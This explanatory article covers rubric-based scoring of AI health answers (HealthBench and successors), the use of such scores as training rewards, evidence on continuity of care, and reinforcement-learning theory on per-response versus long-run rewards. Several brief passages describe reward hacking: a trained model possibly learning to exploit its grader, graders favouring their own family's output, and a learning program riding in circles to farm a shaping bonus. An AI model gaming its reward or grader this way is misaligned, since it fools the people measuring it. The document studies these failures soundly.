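# Scoring single health answers versus care and wellbeing over time

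## How single health answers are scored

AI health assistants use large language models to answer questions about symptoms, test results, medicines and care. Some are general chatbots and some are products for clinicians. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions.

Early tests of these systems used multiple-choice exams written for medical students. These exams show whether a model can pick the right drug from a list, but not whether it would notice that a worried person has left out an important detail, or explain a result in words that person understands. Developers therefore added open questions, and rubrics became the common way to mark them. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, which clinicians usually write. An autograder, itself an AI model, decides whether the answer meets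 each criterion. Simple arithmetic then combines these decisions into a per-response score, which is a score for one answer, judged on the conversation up to that point.

Much of what people want from health care shows only later, such as whether someone follows up a problem, whether a patient changes a habit or learns whom to trust, and whether the patient gets better. How well a score for a single answer can stand in for these outcomes depends on what the score includes.

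### From a conversation to a score

Much of the later work on health rubrics builds on or disputes HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The conversations fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals, answers under uncertainty, and "context-seeking", where the person has left out something the assistant needs to ask about.

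Physicians write a separate rubric for each conversation, listing what a good reply would contain and the mistakes it might contain. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) explain that each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, positive for correct or helpful content and negative for false or harmful content. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, 39% of criteria assess completeness, 33% accuracy and 8% the quality of communication.

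The model under test writes its reply, and the autograder then works through the rubric. OpenAI used its own GPT-4.1 for this. In the open-source version the grader receives the whole conversation, one criterion and an instruction to return a verdict in a fixed format. It judges each criterion separately, so a single reply can take 10 to 20 calls to the grader. The last step is a division:

score = total points of the criteria met ÷ total points of all positive criteria

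Negative criteria enter only the top of the fraction. A perfect reply scores 1, and no reply can score more.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. A 52-year-old writes that a home monitor gave a blood pressure of 158/96 and asks whether to worry. The rubric has five criteria, and the assistant's answer meets three of them:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises repeat readings for a week | +7 | Yes | 7 |
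| Asks about medicines and symptoms | +5 | No | 0 |
| Explains when to seek urgent care | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Tells the person that no doctor is needed | −6 | No | 0 |

The positive points add up to 20 and the answer earns 15, so it scores 0.75. If the same answer had also told the person that they didn't need a doctor, it would have dropped to 9 points, or 0.45.

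Scores can fall below zero. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work at Synduct, a company that sells a clinical assistant, report one of the assistant's worse replies. A clinician described a haemophilia patient with a joint bleed that would not stop and falling blood pressure. The assistant recommended fluids, which earned 7 points. It did not tell the clinician to call for emergency help, so it missed a criterion worth 10 points and also met a negative one worth −10. It recommended factor replacement without a dose and missed another 8. The formula gives −3 points out of 25, or −0.12. Versions of the test handle negative scores differently. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues give raises them all to zero, so a dangerous answer like this one scores the same as a useless one. The Inspect Evals code leaves single scores negative and confines only the final average to the range from 0 to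 1.

Some HealthBench conversations have a single message and others have several exchanges, but all end with a message from the user. The model's task is to give the best possible response to "the user's last message", according to OpenAI as quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Earlier messages serve as context. If the 52-year-old had mentioned two messages earlier that they took ibuprofen daily for back pain, a physician could write a criterion for a final answer that takes this into account, since ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The assistant's earlier messages are supplied with the test and are not scored. The conversation stops after the model's answer, so an answer that asks about medicines gets its 5 points for asking, and the grader never sees what the model would have done with the reply.

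A model's overall result is its average score over all the conversations. Whether to trust that result depends partly on the autograder, GPT-4.1. OpenAI checked its verdicts against those of physicians, and it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. That is a respectable result, but physician agreement is a modest standard. Two physicians on the same rating task commonly diverge by 30 to 40% or more, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google staff.

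Scores from different graders do not seem to be interchangeable. Inspect Evals measured 0.505 for OpenAI's o3 model, using the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the grader and a sample of 250 conversations, while OpenAI reported 0.60. Part of that gap may come from the sample.

### HealthBench Professional and current scores

In 2026, OpenAI followed up with HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians instead of the general public. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists its three areas as care consultation, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote both the conversations and the rubrics, and further rounds of physician review followed. The benchmark still scores one response at a time. *InclusionMed* (2026), by the InclusionMed Collaboration, which independently runs published health benchmarks, describes it as 525 cases that each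 call for the next assistant response in a conversation.

OpenAI had physicians answer questions in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside OpenAI's product for clinicians.

Current scores are adjusted for length because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy positive criteria, whether or not it helps the reader more. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an answer of 2,000 characters keeps its HealthBench Professional score, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points, and shorter answers gain at the same rate. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 falls by about 3.5 points to 64.7. OpenAI first published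 the adjusted score as 63.4 and corrected it on 22 September 2026.

The table gives OpenAI's figures from September 2026. The scores for Claude and Gemini models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement.

| Model | Developer | HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5 |
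| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1 |

OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the autograder, which it describes as the intended procedure. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues would prefer a grader from a different model family than the model under test, because AI graders tend to favour output like their own. A four-point lead therefore deserves some caution.

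The original HealthBench no longer separates the strongest models well. Five recent OpenAI models all score between 55.8 and 58.3 after the length adjustment, and OpenAI believes the test is close to a "noise ceiling", the level beyond which score differences reflect noise more than quality. The InclusionMed Collaboration reached a similar view from its own runs and left HealthBench out of its index.

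Its analysis of HealthBench Professional is more informative because it breaks scores down by type of task. Among the ten highest-ranked models in the index, the median score was 69.1 for patient communication and 55.5 for clinical decision-making. For cases about follow-up and monitoring, the median was 58.2, and scores ranged from 29.0 for Kimi K3 to 85.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. In these cases, the grader marks a single reply to a clinician's question about follow-up, and there is no later contact in which the model could follow up itself.

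### Strengths and weak points

The method's main advantage is scale. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran each of the 525 cases eight times on each of 22 models, producing 92,400 graded answers. An autograder can repeat that grading with the same conversations and criteria every time a developer changes a model, which no panel of clinicians could do. If the developer keeps the grader fixed, they can attribute a change in the score to the model with some confidence.

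Rubrics are also specific. With the rubric, a developer can see that the haemophilia reply lacked a call for help and a dose, whereas a single mark out of ten would only have indicated that something was wrong. Because physicians write the criteria, every score reflects their judgement even though no physician is present during grading. Short of watching real consultations, this is about as direct a way as anyone has devised to test questions such as whether an assistant recognises an emergency from the information it is given.

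Most criticism concerns the weights. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes deriving rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points by hand, without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. In the blood-pressure case, the 7 points for repeat readings and the 5 for urgent-care advice rest on judgement alone.

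Adding up points can also give the same score to answers that carry different risks. An answer to the 52-year-old that asks about medicines and symptoms but leaves out when to seek urgent care also earns 15 of 20, the same as the answer in the table, though many clinicians would think it riskier. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points gained in one place make up for points missed in another. Its own test instead requires an answer to meet a set of thresholds jointly.

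### Rubric scores as training rewards

A score that a machine can compute in seconds is also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a number called the reward rates each one, and the training procedure makes highly rated outputs more likely. The approach works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended it to medicine with rubrics. Their basic reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* closely resembles the HealthBench score:

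r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The formula needs no negative points because the team phrased pitfalls as positive criteria ("The response avoids misinformation"), and an answer that fell into a pitfall got no credit for that criterion.

For each training question, the team drew 16 answers from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had GPT-4o-mini grade them. An algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each answer with the others in its group and adjusted the model. With HealthBench-style scoring, four answers to the blood-pressure question might score 1.0, 0.75, 0.45 and 0.20, an average of 0.60. The model would become more likely to write answers like the two above the average and less likely to write answers like the two below it. Repeating this process over thousands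 of questions teaches the model habits that raise its rubric scores.

Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others. In the version that did best, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark from 1 to 10, so nobody had to set the weights in advance. Training with physicians' rubrics produced a score of 34.8%. Training with rubrics written by an AI model produced 35.9% when that model had a reference answer and 32.0% when it didn't. When the grader gave an overall mark with neither a rubric nor a reference answer, the score was 23.9%. The rubric evidently helped a good deal, and it mattered little whether a physician or a model with a reference answer wrote it. However, all these scores come from HealthBench, which also grades with rubrics. They show that a model can learn to meet physicians' criteria on new questions,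 but not whether it has also learned to exploit the grader.

Writing a new rubric for every question is expensive. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) grouped HealthBench criteria by meaning and, with expert review, reduced them to 29 reusable ones. For instance, criteria against inventing laboratory results and patient details both fall under faithfulness to the available evidence. An AI model selects the criteria that apply to each question. The answer gets +1 for each desirable criterion it meets and −1 for each undesirable one, and the average is the reward used in training. The team, from the health-technology group Optum AI, reports results competitive with training on the physicians' individual rubrics, at much lower cost. It evaluated the trained models on those original rubrics so that they weren't tested on the same criteria used to train them.

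OpenAI says its physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that it turns their feedback into rubrics that researchers use to track its models.

In both training papers, the reward depends only on the conversation so far and one answer to it. *Health-SCORE* removes the model's private reasoning before grading, so only the text the user would see counts. Neither reward formula includes anything that happens after the user reads the answer.

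### Process measures and outcome measures

People who study the quality of health care distinguish process measures, which record whether someone said or did the right things, from outcome measures, which record what happened to the patient, such as symptoms, hospital admission or death. All five criteria in the blood-pressure rubric are process measures, and a grader can check them as soon as the answer is written. Outcome measures for the same person might be their blood pressure six months later or whether they had a stroke in the following ten years. The rubric doesn't cover what the person does between the advice and the outcome, such as taking the readings and booking an appointment.

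Process measures are available immediately and concern something the assistant controls, whereas a stroke also depends on age, smoking, the treatment a doctor chooses and luck. A good assistant whose users are very ill could score badly on outcomes alone. But the value of a process measure depends on its link to outcomes. Advice to repeat blood pressure readings earns 7 points because repeat readings help a doctor tell lasting high blood pressure from a single odd result, and because treating lasting high blood pressure prevents strokes. The answer keeps those points even if the person never takes the readings.

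OpenAI said when it launched HealthBench that scores should reflect real-world impact, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Rubrics are meant to do this by using realistic conversations and physicians' expectations of what good advice will do. Direct evidence on outcomes is much harder to get. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues describe monitoring users' health outcomes as a long-term ideal and warn that the necessary data sit in silos at separate organisations.

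## What continuity of care is and what it is associated with

Continuity of care is the extent to which one person's care is connected over time. Researchers have studied how it is associated with hospital admissions and deaths across whole national populations, which provides rare evidence of what a series of contacts might achieve beyond one good contact. They disagree about how much of the association is causal, mainly because ill people do not choose their doctors at random.

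### Three types of continuity

Primary care, mental health care and nursing long used the word "continuity" in different ways. Haggerty, Reid and colleagues (2003), in *Continuity of care*, reviewed 583 documents from these and other fields and proposed a common definition: the degree to which a patient experiences separate healthcare events as coherent, connected and suited to their medical needs and personal circumstances. Continuity always concerns an individual patient over time, which distinguishes it from good communication within one consultation. Care pathways and case managers may help produce it, but they do not amount to continuity unless the patient's care feels connected.

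The review identified three types:

- Informational continuity is the use of past events and personal circumstances to make current care appropriate for the person.
- Management continuity is a consistent approach to a health condition that adapts as the patient's needs change.
- Relational continuity is an ongoing therapeutic relationship between a patient and one or more providers.

The types often occur together, and they are easiest to tell apart when one is missing. Suppose the 52-year-old with a blood pressure of 158/96 visits the surgery while their own doctor is away. A locum they have never met opens the full record and sees last year's readings and the daily ibuprofen. This is informational continuity without a relationship. If the locum also keeps to the existing plan of a week of home readings and then a decision about tablets, there is management continuity as well. But Haggerty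 and colleagues note that documents tend to cover the medical condition, while knowledge of a patient's preferences, values and circumstances usually builds up in the memory of the people who treat them. The locum may have no way of knowing that the patient's father had a stroke while taking blood pressure tablets, and that the patient has distrusted them ever since.

A doctor who has known the patient for fifteen years would remember the patient's father. Even if the computer system is down, she offers relational continuity and some informational continuity, though she may not recall a dose. But if a hospital changed the patient's medicines last month and the doctor doesn't know, she may undo the change, and neither of them may notice because the visit feels familiar.

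A team can also follow one plan, with a nurse taking readings, a pharmacist adjusting the dose and a doctor reviewing the results. This gives management continuity if the team responds to events. If the tablets make the patient dizzy and the team keeps raising the dose as planned, the care is consistent but lacks management continuity. The patient can also form a relationship with the staff if they keep meeting the same people. In mental health care, the relationship is normally with a team, and the field also values "continuity of contact", meaning that staff stay in touch with patients and monitor their progress instead of waiting for them to come back.

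*Factors affecting the experience of joined-up, continuous primary care*, a study of patients who lack a regular clinician, defines informational continuity as appropriate access to information for patients as well as clinicians.

### How researchers measure it

Large studies usually measure continuity of care using records of who saw whom that health insurers and national registries already hold. Few ask patients how connected their care feels.

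The simplest measure of continuity is the number of years a patient has had the same doctor. It suits countries that assign patients to a named general practitioner (GP), the family doctor who is the first point of contact, but it doesn't capture how often the patient sees that doctor.

The usual provider of care index is the share of a patient's visits that go to their usual doctor. Someone who makes six of ten visits to the same GP scores 0.6. *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021) cites averages of 0.78 for Norway, 0.61 for England, 0.33 for Sweden and between 0.12 and 0.24 for Germany.

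The Bice-Boxerman index also reflects how the remaining visits are spread. If a patient makes N visits in total, of which nⱼ are to doctor j, then

index = (Σ nⱼ² − N) ÷ (N × (N − 1))

The Bice-Boxerman continuity of care index is the probability that two different visits, picked at random, were to the same doctor. It equals 1 if one doctor saw the patient every time and 0 if every visit was to a different doctor. Suppose a patient made ten visits, six to their usual GP and four to one colleague. Squaring the number of visits to each doctor and adding the results gives 36 + 16 = 52. Subtracting the ten visits leaves 42, and dividing by 10 × 9 gives 0.47. If the other four visits had been to four different doctors, the squares would add up to only 40 and the index would be 30 ÷ 90, or 0.33. The usual provider index, which is the share of visits made to the most-seen doctor, is 0.6 in both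 cases.

All of these are proxies, since a patient can see the same doctor for years without trusting them. The results can also depend on which doctors researchers count. Geroldinger, Sauter and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality and continuity of care*, calculated a continuity index in two ways for 51,717 people in Lower Austria who took diabetes drugs. High continuity was associated with higher mortality when they counted visits to doctors of every kind, but they found no association when they counted only GPs. One plausible reason is that a person with diabetes who sees eye and kidney specialists scores low on the broader index while receiving the care they need.

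### Deaths and hospital admissions

Pereira Gray, Sidaway-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Continuity of care with doctors*, reviewed 22 studies from nine countries, and 18 of them linked greater continuity to significantly lower mortality. Two found no association, and a third found an association only among general practices in the least deprived areas. The remaining study, from the United States, linked continuity to higher mortality when it used indices built from insurance claims, but to lower mortality when it used patients' own reports. The methods varied too much for the team to calculate one combined effect. They found no randomised trial that measured deaths, and knew of only three trials of continuity, which showed benefits over fairly short periods.

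A 2020 review limited to primary care had slightly less uniform results. Nine of its twelve studies of deaths from any cause found lower mortality with greater continuity. It, too, found no experiments.

In one of the largest studies, Sandvik and colleagues linked Norwegian national registries for 4,552,978 people to see who died, was admitted to hospital as an emergency or used out-of-hours services during 2018. Norway has assigned residents to a named GP since 2001, and the researchers compared people by how long they had been with their GP, with one year as the baseline.

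| Years with the same GP | Odds ratio for death, unadjusted | Odds ratio for death, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| 4–5 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| 6–10 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
| 11–15 | 1.66 | 0.81 |
| More than 15 | 4.03 | 0.75 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. Fewer than 1% of the population died that year, so an odds ratio of 0.75 means the risk of death was about a quarter lower. After more than 15 years, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.72 for emergency admission and 0.70 for out-of-hours care.

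In the unadjusted figures, people with the longest relationships instead had four times the odds of dying, largely because they were older. Their average age was 56, compared with 35 for people in their first year with a GP. The adjusted figures account for age, sex, education, country of birth, recorded illness, place of residence, frequency of visits and several characteristics of the doctor.

Newer studies have found similar associations. Engström, André and colleagues (2025), in *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations*, reviewed 18 studies with more than 15 million patients. They conclude that higher continuity probably reduces early deaths and hospital admissions by 10 to 15% and emergency department visits by 10 to 20%, and they rate the certainty of each estimate as moderate. Aarhus University's *Having a regular doctor improves patient treatment*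 describes a Danish study of 4.5 million people over 16 years, in which those with a short attachment to their practice had a 20 to 25% higher risk of death and of emergency admission. The study measured attachment to a clinic, which may have several doctors. *Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care* (2026) reports that older people receiving long-term care at home had an 18 to 28% lower risk of several kinds of admission when they saw a doctor they knew rather than a new one.

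### Is continuity the cause?

Sandvik and colleagues argue that the steady fall in risk as the relationship with a GP lengthens indicates a causal effect. The pattern is suggestive, but anything else that changes steadily with the length of the relationship would produce it too. Their measure of illness came from specialist and hospital care and left out psychiatric conditions. A person with severe depression who keeps changing GP in search of help would look healthy in these data and count among the short relationships. An estimate that moves from 4.03 to 0.75 after adjustment also relies heavily on the adjustment being right.

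Measures based on visits have a further problem, because illness changes which clinician a patient sees. A patient whose heart failure is getting worse takes the first available appointment, or goes to the out-of-hours service at night, and is then admitted to hospital. The records show low continuity followed by an admission, although the illness caused both. The bias can also run in the other direction, as when a dying patient sees the same GP every week.

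Hetlevik, Holmås and Monstad (2021) partly avoided this problem in *Continuity of care, measurement and association with hospital admission and mortality*. They studied 757,873 Norwegians aged 60 to 90, measuring continuity in 2016 and 2017 and outcomes in 2018. For each patient, they calculated the usual index and a second one based only on the visits of the other patients on the same GP's list. In their example, three patients share a GP. Patient B makes three of seven visits to that GP and so has a personal score of 0.43. The other two make 20 of their 22 visits to the GP, which gives B a list score of 0.91. A year of illness can lower B's personal score but not B's list score, which reflects how much continuity the GP generally provides.

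A rise of 0.2 in the personal index was associated with 8.3% lower mortality and 8.1% fewer emergency admissions for conditions that good primary care can often manage outside hospital, such as asthma and diabetes. With the list index, the difference in those admissions was only 1.9%, and there was no association with mortality. Hetlevik and colleagues conclude that the conventional measure may overestimate what continuity contributes as a feature of a GP's service. They do not claim to have isolated cause and effect. For example, if GPs who offer more continuity attract sicker patients, the list index could hide a real benefit.

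This is a reason for caution about Engström and colleagues' estimate for early deaths. The estimate rests on four studies, including this one, and the review reports the study's 8.3% without mentioning that the association disappeared with the other index.

### When a doctor leaves

When a GP retires, moves away or falls ill, all their patients lose the relationship at once, regardless of their own health. These departures are therefore natural experiments, events that sort people into groups they did not choose.

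Skarshaug, Kaspersen and colleagues (2021), in *How does general practitioner discontinuity affect healthcare utilisation?*, followed 2.4 million Norwegians whose GP, after a year of steady practice, suddenly stopped seeing patients for at least two months. They compared patients' use of healthcare with their own use in the year before. During the break, the odds of a GP visit in a given month fell by 3 to 5%, and adults' odds of using out-of-hours care rose by 2 to 6%. Overall, emergency admissions hardly changed. But among people aged 65 to 79, the odds of an admission that good primary care might have avoided were 7% higher in the first six months after the break and 11% higher in the next six. The team did not study deaths.

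Vinjerui, Asheim and colleagues tracked almost 1.2 million patients of 819 GPs who retired and 228 who moved to another county, and compared them over five years with similar patients who kept their GP (*What happens to patients when their GP retires or relocates?*, Norwegian SciTech News, 2024). In the first year, patients who lost their GP had 13 to 16 extra contacts with out-of-hours services and emergency departments per 1,000 patients. Their use of general practice and planned hospital care also rose, and the overall increase was 3 to 5%. Mortality did not differ between the groups.

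In Sweden the effect was smaller still. *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) examined 323 departures from group practices, which affected 21,737 patients who had been making about three-quarters of their GP visits to the doctor who left. It compared them with patients at practices that lost nobody, and with patients at the same practice who had never met the departing doctor and so faced the same staff shortage without losing a relationship. The small changes in care that followed a departure came from the shortage, even for patients who had had high continuity beforehand.

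American patients fared worse after their primary care doctor left the workforce. Sabety, Jena and Barnett matched 170,000 such patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people, with 190,000 whose doctor had not left. In the following year, the patients who lost their doctor made 18% fewer primary care visits and 6% more specialist visits, according to NEJM. Physician's Weekly reports that they also made 3.1% more emergency department visits and cost $189 more each per year, with larger effects when the doctor had worked alone. Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens to Medicine Without the 'Good Doctor?'* reports that the harm was greatest for patients who had longer relationships with their doctor.

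In Norway and Sweden, a new GP takes over automatically and the records stay in place, whereas many American patients have to find a new doctor themselves. Some of the American harm may therefore come from losing access to any doctor. Evidence from Germany, where patients must also find their own replacement, only partly fits this explanation. *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization* reports a brief rise of about 3% in hospital stays nine months after a GP leaves.

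Given the departures, losing a long-standing GP is unlikely to raise a patient's risk of death by nearly as much as the 0.75 might suggest. The years with that GP may still have helped. If a doctor persuades someone to take blood pressure tablets in the third year of their relationship, the tablets go on preventing strokes after the doctor retires. On balance, continuity probably prevents some emergency visits and avoidable admissions, especially among older people. Its effect on mortality is uncertain and probably smaller than the headline figures.

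A trial that randomly gave some patients more continuity would provide stronger evidence, but continuity is hard to assign. Sandvik and colleagues describe an English scheme from 2014 that gave patients aged 75 and over a named GP. After two years, researchers found no fall in emergency admissions, but they also found no rise in personal continuity, so the scheme tested little more than the effect of formally naming a GP.

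### Why it might work, and what software could supply

Researchers usually attribute the benefits to the doctor's accumulated knowledge, the doctor's sense of responsibility and the patient's trust. The mortality studies seldom test these explanations, so any argument about which would apply to an AI assistant is partly conjecture.

Of the parts of continuity, software can most plausibly provide knowledge of the patient. In a survey of 133 Norwegian GPs that Sandvik and colleagues cite, doctors needed at least a year, and often five, to build up extensive knowledge of a patient. An assistant with access to the record and past conversations could draw on both in seconds. It could tell the 52-year-old that this month's readings are higher than those in March, and it could take the father's stroke into account if the patient had ever mentioned it. But it would have only the information that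 somebody has typed, uploaded or measured. Engström and colleagues note that a GP who sees a patient repeatedly can compare how they look and behave today with how they normally do. A patient who has grown thin and quiet may not think to report either change. Stored facts also go out of date. If the record still lists ibuprofen after the patient has stopped taking it, the assistant may wrongly attribute a reading to the drug.

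Some indirect evidence suggests that good records can replace part of a relationship with a doctor. Hetlevik and colleagues studied where patients went instead of to their own GP. Visits to other GPs, nearly always in the same practice, had almost no association with emergency admissions. Out-of-hours visits, where the doctor cannot open the GP's records, were clearly associated with them. A higher share of out-of-hours visits, by a typical difference between GPs' patient lists, was associated with 8.3% more avoidable admissions. Shared notes may explain the contrast, but patients may also know several doctors at their practice. In either case, the substitute was a human doctor who could examine them and prescribe.

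An assistant could provide part of management continuity by keeping to the same plan in every conversation, as long as someone tells it when the plan changes. Continuity of contact is technically easy because a program can write to the patient after a week and ask for the readings. An assistant that only answers when the user writes first does not provide this continuity.

Responsibility transfers less well to an assistant. Sandvik and colleagues describe continuity as an implicit contract in which the GP takes personal responsibility for the patient's medical needs. A GP who overlooks something will probably face the same patient again, and may have to answer to a regulator. Developers can copy some of the resulting behaviour, such as chasing an unanswered referral, but a clinic or company would have to take the responsibility. An assistant that can only advise also lacks a GP's authority.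 Norwegian GPs are gatekeepers to hospital care, so some of the lower admission rates may come from doctors who know a patient well enough to decide that they can safely stay at home.

Trust is something the patient feels, and people can come to trust software too. In human care, trust takes time to develop. Engström and colleagues cite a study in which patients needed eight consultations with the same GP before they had an even chance of calling the relationship deep. Trust is supposed to improve health by making people more willing to disclose problems and follow advice, but this only helps if the advice is good.

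Familiarity can also do harm. Engström and colleagues warn that empathy may make a GP reluctant to raise difficult subjects and so delay a diagnosis. Ellegård and colleagues cite studies from other countries in which cancer and chronic conditions were detected sooner after a GP left, in some cases because a new doctor took a fresh look, though they found no such effect in Sweden. An assistant with memory could also fail to take a fresh look, for instance by assuming that each new headache is the tension headache it suggested months earlier. Its developers can test for this in a way no GP can, by running the assistant on the same symptoms with and without the stored history and comparing the two answers.

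## When scoring each answer can and cannot reward good care over time

An assistant trained on scores will learn to follow up and keep to a plan only if doing so raises its scores. Whether per-response scores can produce this behavior is partly a mathematical question, and reinforcement learning theory gives an exact answer.

### One decision or many

The theory describes repeated decisions in terms of states, actions and rewards. A state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next. For the 52-year-old with a blood pressure of 158/96, it includes the reading, the daily ibuprofen and the father's stroke, whether or not anyone has told the assistant about them. An action is whatever the assistant does, usually giving an answer. A reward is a number for how good the immediate result is. The return adds up the rewards over time and counts later ones for less:

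return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a benefit at the next contact counts 90% as much as the same benefit today, and one at the contact after that counts 81% as much.

In a contextual bandit, the assistant faces a state, gives one answer and receives one reward, and then the problem ends. In a Markov decision process, the answer also affects the next state, where the assistant must answer again. If an answer persuades the 52-year-old to keep a diary of readings, every later conversation about their blood pressure starts from a better state.

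Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of training on human preferences as a bandit, a one-step decision process. The rubric rewards of Gunjal and colleagues and of *Health-SCORE* have the same form. Shani and colleagues object that this form misjudges some answers. Users usually want a direct answer, but a chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask for it. Raters who see only the chatbot's question can't tell how the user will reply or whether the chatbot will use the reply well.

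### The condition for a sufficient score

The long-run value of an answer, written Q\*(s, a), is the return to expect if the assistant gives answer a in state s and then acts as well as possible at every later contact. It has two parts:

Q\*(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γV\*(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and V\*(s′) is the long-run value of the best answer available there. The best possible assistant gives the answer with the highest Q\* in every state, so a per-response score is sufficient if it ranks the answers in every state in the same order as Q\*. If an assistant always finds the top-scoring answer, the score and Q\* only need to agree on which answer is best. Real assistants often miss that answer, so the ranking of the other answers matters too.

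A score can meet this condition without measuring anything that happens later. If someone asks whether paracetamol and ibuprofen are safe together, most correct answers probably leave the person in much the same state, so the later part of Q\* is the same for all of them and only the immediate part affects their ranking. In other cases, the later effects favour the answer that already scores best. The haemophilia patient whose joint bleed would not stop needed emergency help, and an answer that says so is better both now and later. The condition can fail when a slightly worse answer today leads to a much better state next week.

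Scores can rank the answers to each question correctly and still give the higher average to the assistant whose answers are worth less in the long run. Suppose assistant X scores 0.9 and assistant Y 0.6 on a question about a cold, and the long-run values of their answers are 1.1 and 1.0. On a blood-pressure question, X scores 0.7 and Y 0.8, and the long-run values are 3 and 6. The scores rank the answers correctly both times, but X has the higher average, 0.80 against 0.70, while Y's answers are worth 7.0 in total and X's only 4.1. Average scores are a trustworthy way to compare assistants only if differences in score are proportional to differences in long-run value, on the same scale in every conversation.

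### Two answers about blood pressure

Here are two invented answers to the 52-year-old. Answer A explains what the two numbers mean, how to measure properly, which foods to cut down on and when to seek urgent care. Answer B explains less, but it covers urgent care, asks for readings every morning and evening for a week, and suggests going through them together on Sunday.

| Answer | Per-response score | Users who return with readings | Average value of those returns, at 10 units each |
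|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 30% | 3 |
| B | 0.75 | 60% | 6 |

If a return is worth 10 units, B is worth 6 and A is worth 3. Adding the per-response score as an immediate reward in the same units brings the totals to 6.75 for B and 3.90 for A. The 10 is an assumption, but B comes out ahead whenever a return is worth more than 0.5, which is the 0.15 difference in score divided by the 0.3 difference in return rates.

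The training procedure that Gunjal and colleagues used would receive only the scores. It would make A more likely and B less likely, and over many such updates the share of people who return would move towards 30%.

Returning is useful here only because a week of readings helps a doctor decide about treatment. Some people who never return will have taken their readings straight to a GP, and an answer that frightened people would bring many of them back.

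### Step-by-step rewards that keep the best policy

Learning is slow when rewards arrive only at the end of a long task, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. A rubric does something similar when it gives points today for advice that should help next month. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when rewards can be added without changing which behavior is optimal.

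In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) shows how bonuses for progress can go wrong. A cyclist earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so the cyclist does best by going round in circles for ever. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which this happened. Their learning program rode its bicycle in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because they had rewarded it for riding towards the goal and not punished it for riding away.

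The remedy is to give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay only for changes in it. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ must be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With the right potentials, the cyclist gets 3 for a step forward and loses 3 for a step back, so circling no longer earns any net reward. By the theorem, a policy is best with the added rewards if and only if it is best without them.

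The proof rests on cancellation. Without discounting, whatever potential the assistant gains at one contact is subtracted at the next, so the additions sum to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. Neither depends on what the assistant did in between. With discounting, the same cancellation gives

new Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Every answer available in a given state loses the same amount, so their order stays the same. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that no other change to the rewards, except rescaling them, is guaranteed to keep the best policy best unless we know more about the problem.

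In the blood-pressure case, the potential might be how much the assistant knows about the person. Asking about medicines would then earn credit at the first contact but not at the second, since the assistant would learn nothing new. A rubric criterion that gives 5 points for asking would award the points both times, unless its author knew that the person had already answered.

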